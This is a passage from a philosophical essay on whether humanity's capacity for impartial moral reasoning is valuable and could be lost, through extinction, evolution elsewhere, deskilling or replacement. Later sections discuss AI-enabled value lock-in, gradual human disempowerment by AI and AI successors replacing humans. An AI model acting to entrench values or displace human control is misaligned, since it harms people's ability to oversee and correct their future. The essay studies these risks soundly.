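Option value seems to give moral reasoning a role even if we suspect that the future will be bad, because the worst won't happen if our descendants can recognise this and stop. But they have to be both able and willing to stop. They would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what space settlement would be like. They would also have to be unselfish enough to give up the profits, and organised enough to prevent even one group from leaving without permission.

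Brauner and Grosse-Holz object that people like this would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. They expect the worst futures to come mostly from indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option well. Similarly, a grandmother who can't decide whether to sell the family's woodland might leave the choice to her grandchildren. Wise grandchildren would choose well, but they would also have looked after the wood, and leaving the choice to greedy ones wouldn't help it.

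Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented figures for the value of settling space. They suppose we are unsure whether we would, on reflection, think preventing suffering far more important than creating happiness, and unsure whether the people in charge will be indifferent or good.

| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters far more | −100 | −10 |
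| Happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good people who discovered that preventing suffering mattered far more would stay at home, which changes their outcome from −10 to 0. This raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent people could also recognise and refuse a bad future, the average would be 25. Most of this possible benefit is lost because indifferent people don't want to prevent the futures that most need preventing.

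A larger model gave a similar result. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz were 90% confident that the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth 0.07. They expect the option to be worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics than to someone who fears that future people won't be altruistic, because good successors could resolve only the ethical doubts.

Other writers have reached the same conclusion. Lukas Gloor, in a passage quoted by *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, expects most future suffering to come from things going wrong before compassionate people can take control, rather than from a plan adopted after careful thought. Those who suffer are also less likely than others to have the option of stopping it, according to *The expected value of the long term future*; farmed pigs, for example, have no say in whether the farm closes.

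This objection is strong against the idea that survival by itself preserves the chance to correct our mistakes, but much weaker against the value of moral reasoning. Greedy grandchildren choose badly because they don't reason impartially or don't act on the result, so the objection is a reason to care whether the survivors use the capacity. One reply to the post on option value is more troubling for moral reasoning itself. Its writer fears that people could reflect carefully and still endorse harsh retribution, or risk enormous suffering for enormous benefits. Even when all four abilities work, they don't guarantee a humane conclusion, especially if, as Street argues, reflection can only test our values against one another.

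### Why a very good future may need people who aim at it

The option value argument is about avoiding bad futures, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are more concerned with futures that are pleasant but much worse than they could have been. In "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), they define a best feasible future as one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile. A mostly great future has at least half that value, with extinction counting as zero. They argue that few futures are that good, so people are unlikely to reach one unless they deliberately try.

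One of their reasons is that societies have often done terrible things that seemed normal at the time. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. A society could make a similar mistake while almost everyone in it was content. Suppose a hundred billion people live in freedom and abundance but also own computers with conscious minds and use them however they like. If those minds matter morally, the society's treatment of them could outweigh much of its good.

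Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02 because of the one very low score. They compare this with a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. The comparison is fair for one life, since depression can spoil everything else in it, but it is less convincing for a whole world, where a terrible wrong to some people needn't spoil everyone else's friendships. If the factors add up instead of multiplying, one mistake does less damage and a wider range of futures would be good.

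If the target is narrow, people's motives matter. Suppose Nadia wants to drive her neighbour to dialysis, and this happens to be the best thing she can do. If she learned that someone else needed her more, she might stick to her plan, or she might change it because she wants to do whatever is best. *Convergence and Compromise* calls this last motive being moved by the good *de dicto*. It requires Nadia to act on her moral judgement and to correct it when she hears a good argument.

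People have made the world much richer mostly by trying to enrich themselves and their families. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest can produce a mostly great future, because some of those affected have nothing to offer in return for better treatment. Oppressed people can protest, strike and persuade, and a great deal of moral progress has come about that way. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers could also design conscious machines that never complained. Without pressure from these animals and machines, someone would still have to ask how they were faring.

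### How likely that is

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people will come to agree on what is good and be moved to pursue it. People agree about a lot today, but this is partly because health and wealth are useful whatever one's goals are. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Prolonged moral reflection could separate people's moral views in the same way.

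The argument doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. If it is, the correct morality may seem strange to most people, who might avoid learning it or learn it and not care. If it isn't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences were best.

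Wealth also does not seem to make people much more generous. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for bargaining. If most people don't care how conscious machines fare, but treating them well takes few resources, a small minority who do care could offer the rest something in exchange for doing so. Moral reasoners could then do a great deal of good without being a majority. But someone could also bargain by threatening to torment animals unless the people who care about them gave up resources. If suffering counts for a hundred times as much as happiness, using even 1% of the world's resources to carry out such threats could make the future worse than extinction.

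MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would on average have less than 1% of the value of the best feasible one. His estimate in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is higher, at 5–10%, mainly because of the possibility of bargaining. This is an estimate of the future's average value, not of the probability that people will be moved by the good, for which the essays give no single figure. A future worth a small fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than the world today.

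Estimates like these can make moral improvement look much more important than survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a typical surviving future has 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating all risk of disaster would add 2 percentage points of that value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72. MacAskill admits that nobody knows how to make surviving futures that good, and that this is the strongest objection to making it a priority.

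The calculation also relies on an unusual way of measuring value. If a wonderful future has only 10% of the best feasible value, then a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is better than the wonderful future for certain. Anyone who can't believe that should conclude that good futures are easier to reach than the essays suggest. Moral reasoning would then matter less for the final improvements, but just as much for the chickens.

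### An illustrative calculation

Invented figures can show how these arguments affect the value of moral reasoning. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a future worth +100, a 20% chance of one worth −50, and a 50% chance of one worth 0. The good futures add 30 and the bad ones subtract 10, so the expected value is 20. If people notice what is going wrong in half the bad futures and stop it, so that those futures are worth 0 instead, the bad futures subtract only 5. The expected value rises to 25, so moral correction is worth 5.

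Brauner and Grosse-Holz would say it is too optimistic to assume that moral correction halts half the bad futures, because the people in charge of most of them wouldn't want to halt them. If it halts only one in ten, the total is 21, of which correction adds 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill would look for a larger gain from people aiming at the good. If those people turned one in ten of the neutral futures into good ones, the chance of a good future would rise from 30% to 35%, adding another 5.

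All these figures leave out any harm that moral reasoning might cause. A movement convinced by a bad argument might turn a neutral future into a terrible one, and that harm would have to be subtracted from the total.

### The animals we farm

Humans might rescue wild animals, but they also slaughter about 130 million pigs and eight billion chickens a year in the United States alone, according to May's *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*. At that rate, an American who eats meat for 65 years eats more than 1,500 chickens. On factory farms, workers take piglets from their mothers after three or four weeks and put them in crowded pens with concrete floors. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries.

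The philosopher Todd May concludes that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. In a New York Times essay, republished by Gulf News as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he accepts that the world would lose art, science and a kind of reason that other animals lack. But he thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice even one person to save the works of Shakespeare. He argues that if human achievements aren't worth one innocent life, they can't be worth the suffering of so many animals.

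We may be reluctant to sacrifice someone for Shakespeare's plays because we have a rule against killing, rather than because we have a low opinion of the plays. Another of May's examples avoids this problem. If a bomb is about to go off in the Louvre and rescuers can save either several people or the paintings, hardly anyone would choose the paintings. This suggests that great suffering can outweigh great art. But people can use moral reasoning, unlike a painting, to reduce the very suffering it is being weighed against. A better comparison would be a rescue team that had caused some of the accidents it responds to. Whether to keep the team would depend on whether it was likely to improve.

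May himself says that the harm isn't necessary. People could close factory farms, though he points out that those who can afford only cheap meat would need help with the change. He also expects animal suffering to fall sharply if humans went extinct. That is plausible for farmed animals, but wild animals would move into the empty fields and cities. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our effect on wild animals probably matters more than our effect on farmed ones, because there are so many more wild animals. If most wild lives are bad, human extinction could increase total suffering.

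### The capacity or its disuse

People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat and had the engineering to produce it, not because they wanted to hurt animals. A species with our appetites and machines but no moral reasoning would have built the same farms, and none of its members would have written May's essay. In that sense, the farms are evidence that we failed to use our capacity for impartial moral reasoning, not that the capacity itself is bad.

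That defence works if we are comparing humans who can reason morally with humans who can't, but not if we are comparing survival with extinction, because then we have to consider the whole species, including its appetites. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that reason can't be split into separate abilities, we can't keep the intelligence that lets us question a farm without also keeping the intelligence that let us design it.

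Disuse still reduces the capacity's instrumental value. If people rarely act on what they owe to animals, moral reasoning does animals little good, however much it could do. The history of farming is therefore evidence about how much good to expect from it. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, even though philosophers had been arguing against them for decades. This should worry anyone who estimates that moral reasoning will halt half of bad futures.

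Some evidence points the other way. The Quakers gave up slaveholding although it was profitable, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that people will eventually farm far fewer animals, for both moral and economic reasons. If the main cause is cheap lab-grown meat, though, technology will have helped the animals more than moral argument did.

### Whether anything could make up for agony

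Nadia's neighbour might think a painful operation worth having for many more good years. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, suggests that some pain may be too terrible for any amount of good to make up for it. He asks readers to choose between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much pleasure as they like. He thinks choosing extinction is reasonable. If so, it might be better not to deflect an asteroid that was about to destroy all life on Earth. He says only that extinction *might* be good, and that philosophers should give the question much more attention.

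Crisp also borrows a test from C. I. Lewis, in which God offers you the chance to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if life goes on. Crisp wouldn't accept. Dread of the torture could make anyone refuse, even if the pleasures were worth more. But when we feel well, we may make the opposite mistake and underrate pain. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered for years from a tumour, found during a remission that she could no longer recall what the pain was like.

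Even if Crisp is right, his argument doesn't support the extinction of humans alone. His asteroid kills everything, ending all agony on Earth. A disease that killed only humans would leave other animals to be eaten alive or to die slowly of infections. If no amount of good can make up for such pain, then preventing it is more important than almost anything else, and moral reasoners are the only known beings that can make this their aim. The view would count against humanity's survival only if humans were likely to cause more agony than they prevented. Torturers, factory farms and careless space settlers make that a serious possibility, but it depends on what people will do, which no theory about the badness of pain can predict.

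### When it is time to stop

Handfield, in *A good exit*, starts from the fact that humanity can't last forever. Even if people left the Earth before it became too hot to live on, they would eventually run out of usable energy. So extinction can only be delayed, and at some point the people in every further generation will have wretched lives.

Handfield uses a simple model to show why people might carry on regardless. The well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

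*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

Here *pᵢ* stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys itself, such as pleasure, and *sᵢ(n)* stands for what it gains when later generations continue its projects, for instance by maintaining the just institutions it worked for. Suppose the people alive near the end have private goods worth 50, and would gain another 10 if one more generation took over their work. That generation's own lives would be worth −30. By having children, the parents would raise their own well-being from 50 to 60, but the simple sum of everyone's well-being would fall from 50 to 30. Their ties to their own projects therefore give them a reason to have children, even though they have impartial reasons not to.

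Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. It doesn't arise now, at least for people who think good lives can compensate for bad ones, because later generations might flourish even after a nuclear war. Impartial reasons count against humanity's survival only when there is no longer any real prospect of better times.

This limits the instrumental argument, because helping others can be a reason to keep moral reasoners in existence only while they can do more good than harm. But it doesn't support the idea that the capacity is bad, or that we would be better off without it. Creatures that couldn't reason impartially would keep having young in the fading heat for as long as their bodies allowed, never realizing that they could spare the next generation. People could see that they ought to stop, although Handfield warns that they would have strong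 motives not to see it, and that admitting it might take great moral courage.

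## How the capacity could be lost, and whether it could return

Handfield's last generations have no better times ahead of them, but if humans went extinct this century, the Earth would still have a long future. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate that the slowly brightening Sun will end complex life here between 0.8 and 1.3 billion years from now. In that time another species might start to ask what it owes to others, in which case human extinction would only interrupt moral reasoning on Earth.

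### Whether it could evolve again

Evolution sometimes repeats itself. According to Big Think, sea turtles with flat, crushing jaws for eating seagrass died out locally when their habitat changed, and similar turtles with the same jaws evolved when it changed back. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago. If an ape typically needs that long to evolve into something like us, a billion years is enough for more than 150 attempts.

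Chimpanzees have had the same six million years as our lineage and haven't developed the capacity. Our own lineage is a poor guide to the odds, because we could only be asking the question if it had succeeded. The apes might not outlive us either. According to an article in The Conversation, they are the species most at risk from any new disease that wiped us out. An asteroid impact could leave even fewer species from which the capacity might evolve again, since the one that killed the dinosaurs also killed nearly every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms.

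In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a more general reason for pessimism. The Sun's lifespan and the pace of evolution are unrelated, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligent life typically took about as long to evolve as a planet like ours stays habitable. It probably takes either much less time or much more. If it took much less, we should have appeared when the Earth was young, but we appeared after more than four billion years, with only about one billion left. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet allows, and that we live on one of the few planets where it evolved in time because the others have no one to observe them.

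Carter's explanation was that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". On planets where evolution completes every step, the steps tend to be spread over the whole habitable period, and the time left after the last of *n* steps is about 1/(*n* + 1) of the total. Four hard steps would leave about a fifth of the Earth's five and a half billion habitable years, which is close to what we observe.

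Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the idea using the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They began with no assumption, even a rough one, about how long each should take. They found that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

This sounds like bad news for a second moral species, but most of the steps wouldn't have to happen again. Human extinction would leave complex cells, sex and animals in place, unless the catastrophe was enormous. So the important question is whether the *last* step was hard. Carter originally thought it was. If the average wait for that step is *β* years, and *T* years remain, the chance that it happens in time is

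*P = 1 − e^(−T/β)*

With a billion years left, the chance is about 10% if the average wait is ten billion years and 0.1% if it is a trillion.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first lineage to succeed may have kept the others out. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that humans then prevented others from following by taking over the way of life it made possible.

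Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for why humans arrived so late. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere didn't reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans were impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had said that a model explaining the long delays without rare accidents could overturn their conclusion. Mills and colleagues have produced such a model, though they claim only that it is a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not that it refutes it.

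The two models predict different outcomes if humans go extinct. If humans are keeping other species from evolving the capacity, another clever animal could evolve it once we were gone. If evolving it instead requires a hard step, that step would be as hard for another animal as it was for our ancestors.

Oxygen can't be the whole explanation, though, because there has been enough of it for human-like animals for 400 million years, and as far as we know they have evolved only in one small branch of the apes. The Conversation similarly notes that none of the other animals that have dominated the Earth had anything like our intelligence, so dominance doesn't require it, and evolution favours it only when it leads to more offspring. If 400 million years were the typical wait, there would be about a 92% chance that intelligence would evolve again within a billion years. But that estimate relies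 on one case, and we could only have observed a case that succeeded, so it would be rash to call the return of intelligence either likely or unlikely.

Intelligence also wouldn't guarantee moral reasoning. If Tomasello is right, our ancestors began to see one another as equivalent because they had to work together to find food. Octopuses use tools but mostly live alone, so their descendants might build radio telescopes without wondering whether a stranger's pain gave them a reason to act.

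Suppose there is a 50% chance that a species with all four abilities appears, on average halfway through the remaining billion years. If humans would otherwise have lasted the whole time, the new species would on average make up for a quarter of the lost years. Someone who thinks that moral reasoning used well has final value, and that each year of it counts equally, should then reduce the loss by a quarter. The instrumental loss is harder to make up for, because an animal that dies of a painful infection 200 million years from now can't be helped by a species that evolves 300 million years later. However, with humans gone, there would also be no animals on factory farms in the meantime.

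The newcomers would also have to start again. They wouldn't know what Woolman said to the slaveholders, and might need thousands of years to work it out. Frick thinks the right response to something valuable is to look after it. If he is right, the chance that a substitute will appear in the distant future is a poor excuse for neglecting the capacity we have now.

### Moral agents elsewhere

Moral reasoning might also survive us if beings on another planet already do it. Two years before *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote an influential paper on how likely this is. The usual method, the Drake equation, estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as how fast stars form, how often life begins on suitable planets, and how long a civilisation lasts. People who use a best guess for each factor often get a large number, and then wonder why we have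 seen no sign of other civilisations.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show why this is a mistake with a simple example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. All we know about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

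Our real uncertainty is far greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues treat this as uncertain by some 200 orders of magnitude. Before considering that we have seen no aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Considering it raises these figures to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The ranges are wide because some observations are stronger evidence than others. Finding no radio signals from nearby stars is weak evidence that we are alone, while seeing no sign that anyone has settled the galaxy is much stronger evidence, if settling it is feasible.

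These percentages reflect our ignorance, as the paper says, and better biology could change them a great deal. The model of Mills and colleagues would raise the chance that we are not alone if it proved right about the origin of life as well as the later steps. In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues used hard steps to argue that humanity has appeared early in the universe's history, and that the best explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon leave no room for latecomers. They estimated that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, though we can't see them yet. If there are no hard steps, that argument loses much of its support.

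Even if humans are the only moral reasoners in the universe, Earth might produce another moral species after we are gone. Life may begin on very few planets, yet fairly often lead to moral reasoners once it has produced animals.

For the instrumental value of moral reasoning, the distance to other moral agents matters more than their number. Kind inhabitants of another galaxy can't treat a sick fox in Poland. A comment under a blog post by Kahane points out that, because the universe is expanding, light sent from here today will never reach galaxies beyond about five gigaparsecs, or 16 billion light years. Agents out there could never help or harm anything on Earth. Agents who might come here would reduce the loss only if they were decent, and Hanson's civilisations could be good at expanding without being decent.

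### Being the only ones, or one of infinitely many

Kahane's (2016) blog post *Anybody Out There?* is about how the existence of other civilisations would affect our importance. Kahane writes that our disappearance would be "no more than a sad footnote" if the universe is full of intelligent life, but might be the end of all intelligent life anywhere if we are alone.

*Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) gives the longer argument behind this, which depends on a distinction between value and significance. A headache is equally bad in a small universe and a vast one, because its badness depends on what it feels like. Its significance is how much attention it deserves compared with everything else, so it can shrink as we take more things into account. After a terrible accident, nobody should fret about a stain on his suit, although the stain is just as ugly as before. The possibility that the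 universe contains many other beings therefore threatens our significance, but its size alone does not, because nearly all of it is empty.

If Kahane is right, discovering aliens would make the end of human moral reasoning less significant but no less bad. For someone deciding whether to prevent it, how bad it is seems more important than how significant it is. A surgeon, for example, has as much reason to save a patient in a city of ten million as in a village of fifty.

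Kahane adds, however, that rarity can increase a thing's value. A broken antique statue is worth more if it is the only one of its kind. This might apply to moral reasoning, depending on where its final value lies. Perhaps it lies in there being *somebody* in the universe who can tell right from wrong and act on it. Losing humanity would then be a terrible loss if nobody else could do this, but otherwise a small one, like losing one of many copies of *Hamlet*. Or perhaps each good use of moral reasoning adds value, as Hurka's theory implies. Nadia's concern for her neighbour would then be worth the same even if a billion aliens showed similar concern for theirs. A defender of the value premise has to choose between these views, and the size of the loss depends heavily on who else exists only if the first is right.

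An infinite universe would push the first view to an extreme. Knutzen's *Every History* starts from the fact that several theories physicists take seriously imply an infinite universe, though the argument doesn't depend on those theories being true. An infinite universe contains infinitely many regions the size of the one we can see, with matter arranged differently in each. Anything that has some chance of happening in such a region happens somewhere. So somewhere a woman almost exactly like Nadia stays on the sofa. Humanity died out in the Ice Age on some planets very like ours, and it lasts for billions of years on others.

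In such a universe nobody can alter the overall pattern. If two-thirds of the Nadias help, the laws of physics determine that proportion, and our Nadia's decision doesn't change it. Moral reasoning would always exist somewhere, whatever happened to us, so the premise that it could be lost would be false of the universe as a whole. Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe", which gives no place special weight, seems to provide no reason to care whether humanity ends in the 22nd century or the 567th.

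Knutzen doesn't conclude that extinction wouldn't matter. A father who hears his daughter crying has just as much reason to comfort her after learning that a father like him on another planet doesn't bother. Frick's and Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to survive are similar, because they concern how to treat something valuable that is in front of us.

People who care about the best overall outcome can also say that extinction here would make our region worse without making any other region better, even if the total value of the universe is infinite and stays the same. Knutzen accepts that a principle like this may work, but asks why, from a standpoint that favours no location, it should matter that *we* are in one of the worse regions. The natural answer is that this is the only region we can affect. That is enough for practical purposes, and it means the loss premise needs to be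 true only of the part of the universe within our reach.

### Losing the ability while people survive

Humans might also lose the capacity without dying out. Finneron-Burns imagines a "Stupid Virus" that spreads around the world and takes away people's ability to reason. They still eat, sleep and have children, but have lost complex language, science and art. She argues that anyone who fears extinction because it would end human achievement should consider this no better, and that humanity would have ended even though humans survived.

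That seems right if the damage is permanent. If it isn't, even someone who cares only about moral reasoning should prefer the virus to extinction. The survivors' great-grandchildren might be immune, and they would have human brains, human hands and the remains of libraries. They could be arguing about justice again within a few thousand years, with no further evolution needed.

A more selective virus would remove moral reasoning but leave the rest of what Finneron-Burns values. People might be as clever, musical and affectionate as before, but unable to see a stranger's suffering as a reason to act. They could still meet her definition of humanity, which requires human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Yet they would be much like the contented creatures who never ask what they owe to anyone.

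If moral reasoning is a skill, people could lose it through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" in a 2015 article, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. She started from Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, and compared the possible loss of moral skills to craftsmen's loss of skill when machines took over their work. Robots that look after the elderly, for instance, could spare families exhausting work, but might also deprive them of the experience through which people learn to notice what someone else needs. Vallor thought that well-designed technology could just as well improve our moral skills.

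Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant to settle every conflict between people who want her help. After ten years she may be out of practice at weighing their claims impartially. The risk is greater for her children, because children who never hear adults argue about what is fair might not learn to reason about it themselves. A society could lose the capacity for impartial moral reasoning in two generations without any change in its members' brains.

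The evidence that this is happening is indirect. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors found growths in about 28% of the earlier examinations and about 22% of the later ones. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting growths relies more on eyesight than on moral reasoning.

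Another study from 2025, by Nils Köbis and colleagues in *Nature*, did involve moral conduct. Participants rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them, and they only had to tell it how much to favour profit over accuracy, 12–16% were. The experiment suggests that delegation can weaken the third ability, to be moved by a moral judgement, at least temporarily. It doesn't show that participants' judgement got worse, because they probably still knew that cheating was wrong and found it easier when a machine did it and they didn't have to ask for it outright.

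To test for deskilling itself, researchers would have to give some people AI advice on moral problems for several months, give others none, and then compare how well the two groups handled new problems alone. The kind of advice would probably matter. An assistant that asked Nadia, as her brother did, whether she would accept her rule if she were the one in the wheelchair might make her a better reasoner.

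### Keeping the ability but not using it

People can also keep an ability but stop using it, because a government forbids it or because nobody sees the point any more. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of "value lock-in", in which one set of values takes over and persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of philosophy competed for centuries until the Qin emperor suppressed most of them. The Qin dynasty soon collapsed, and its successor, the Han dynasty, eventually made Confucianism the official doctrine.

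Past attempts to make a society's values permanent have failed because rulers die, their heirs disagree, and rivals invade. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A ruler could give his values to machines that don't age and can copy themselves exactly, and these machines could run the police, the army and the schools. The people in such a society might be as intelligent as Woolman and his listeners, but anyone who went from house to house asking awkward questions would have little chance of changing its values.

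The entrenched values could even be good. A state's founders might happen to be right about everything, and its machines might have vaccinated the foxes, closed the factory farms and fed everyone, while its citizens obey the rules without asking what justifies them. These citizens have lost none of the instrumental value of moral reasoning, unless a problem arises that the founders didn't foresee. But if the final value of moral reasoning lies in using it well, they have lost nearly all of that value.

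In practice the founders would almost certainly be wrong about something. Moorhouse and MacAskill list past wrongs that seemed normal at the time, which is a reason to expect this. A society that had locked in the moral views of 1700 would still have slaves. So entrenchment would usually destroy instrumental value as well, by disabling the fourth ability, which is to correct a judgement by argument.

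### Losing the power to act

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another way to lose control of the future in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they couldn't function without us. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to listen when people object. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and fights the wars, that reason weakens. This could happen without any machine rebelling, because each company and government would find it cheaper to rely on people a little less, and those that refused would fall behind their competitors.

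People in this position could still have all four abilities and use them every day. They might see clearly that the new machines were mistreating animals, and organise a protest that had no effect. Kant would say that their good will kept its full value, as Nadia's does when her engine fails. They could also still help one another in small ways. But they would lose most of the instrumental value of moral reasoning, especially for creatures that depend on large institutions to treat them well. This is almost the reverse of the state with perfect founders, where the animals do well but nobody thinks about why.

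The loss might not stop there. Citizens whose arguments never change anything may stop arguing, and their children may not learn how.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions isn't enough by itself, because people may still have the right to overrule the system, another system to replace it with, and institutions that could change the arrangement.

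But the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, so these protections could weaken without anyone deciding to give them up. A hospital might use software to allocate its dialysis slots, and the software may do this more fairly than tired staff would. The hospital could formally cancel the arrangement at any time, but after thirty years it may have nobody left who knows how to choose between two patients.

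## Replacement by other minds

People survive in all of these cases. If other minds took our place, whether moral reasoning continued would depend on what those minds were like. They might be our altered descendants, still arguing about justice, or machines that never consider it.

### Who counts as humanity

Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include our successors. Ord counts any new moral agents we give rise to. Nick Bostrom, who helped found the study of existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological.

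These definitions give different results for the contented creatures who never ask what they owe to anyone. If such creatures were intelligent and descended from us, Bostrom would count them as humanity. Greaves and MacAskill probably would too, since a creature's interests can matter as much as ours even if it can't reason about anyone else's. Ord's extension wouldn't cover them, because they aren't moral agents. His definition therefore fits the capacity for moral reasoning best, but not perfectly. It would count a moral robot that we built as humanity but not a moral species that evolved from octopuses after our extinction, although moral reasoning would exist in both cases.

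Bostrom argues that the biological concept of a species doesn't match what we have reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer have children with anyone alive today, this needn't be a catastrophe, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became. That is hard to dispute, since nobody admires Woolman for his biology.

Finneron-Burns agrees that species membership isn't enough. She thinks humanity would be over if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman, who could barely feed themselves and could never rebuild. She says the same of a world where everybody's life is wretched, so her definition requires reason, culture and flourishing as well as human bodies. The requirement of human bodies excludes machines. She defends it with Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us because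 we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction.

Kinship doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. A farmer may badly want his daughter to take over the farm. If she can't, he will still want a capable stranger to run it so that the animals don't starve.

Torres warns that two people can agree on avoiding human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. A definition can't settle which of them is right, so it is more useful to ask what would survive under each kind of successor.

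### Five possible successors

Whether something of value would be lost if other minds replaced humans as moral reasoners depends on why we value moral reasoning. We might value it for its own sake, no matter who does it, or for its effects. On a conservation view like Frick's or Cohen's, we might value it as an existing human practice.

| Successor | Final-value view | Instrumental view | Conservation view |
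|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | Survives if they still reason morally | Survives, and may grow | Survives unless they become too unlike us |
| Uploaded human minds | Survives if they are conscious | Survives | Mostly survives, without human bodies |
| Conscious, moral AI | Survives | Survives | Human practice ends, though its tradition may continue |
| Moral AI without experience | Doubtful | Survives while there is anyone to help | Mostly lost |
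| Capable but indifferent AI | Lost | Lost, and may do great harm | Lost |

**Enhanced humans.** Suppose parents use genetic engineering and brain implants until, after several centuries, their descendants live for 300 years and remember everything they read. These people might reason about justice better than we do, or worse if parents had preferred ambition to conscience. According to Mogensen, people who want to conserve what exists will naturally look for mental and physical similarity to us, and won't count radically alien descendants as human. People who care about the quality of the values that govern the future will accept descendants of any kind, provided they became alien for the right reasons. The Pennsylvania Quakers changed their minds about slavery because Woolman and others argued with them. If a drug in the water had produced the same change, we would have less reason to trust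 the next one.

**Uploaded minds.** An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's computations. Bostrom says a successful upload would keep the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. An uploaded Nadia would still remember driving her neighbour to dialysis, and why. But if the transfer failed to preserve consciousness, we couldn't find out by asking her, because she would answer exactly as Nadia would.

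Finneron-Burns adds that uploads in robot bodies would feel no physical pain, though they would probably still feel emotional pain. Emotional pain might be enough to make them capable of moral concern on Véliz's view, which requires only a general acquaintance with suffering. But minds created later, with no memory of having a body, might find a sick fox's pain easier to ignore.

**Conscious, moral AI.** Frick imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. He says that the human species survives, but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If we want to conserve a tradition, conscious machines that have read Woolman's journal and continue the argument preserve more of it than these humans do.

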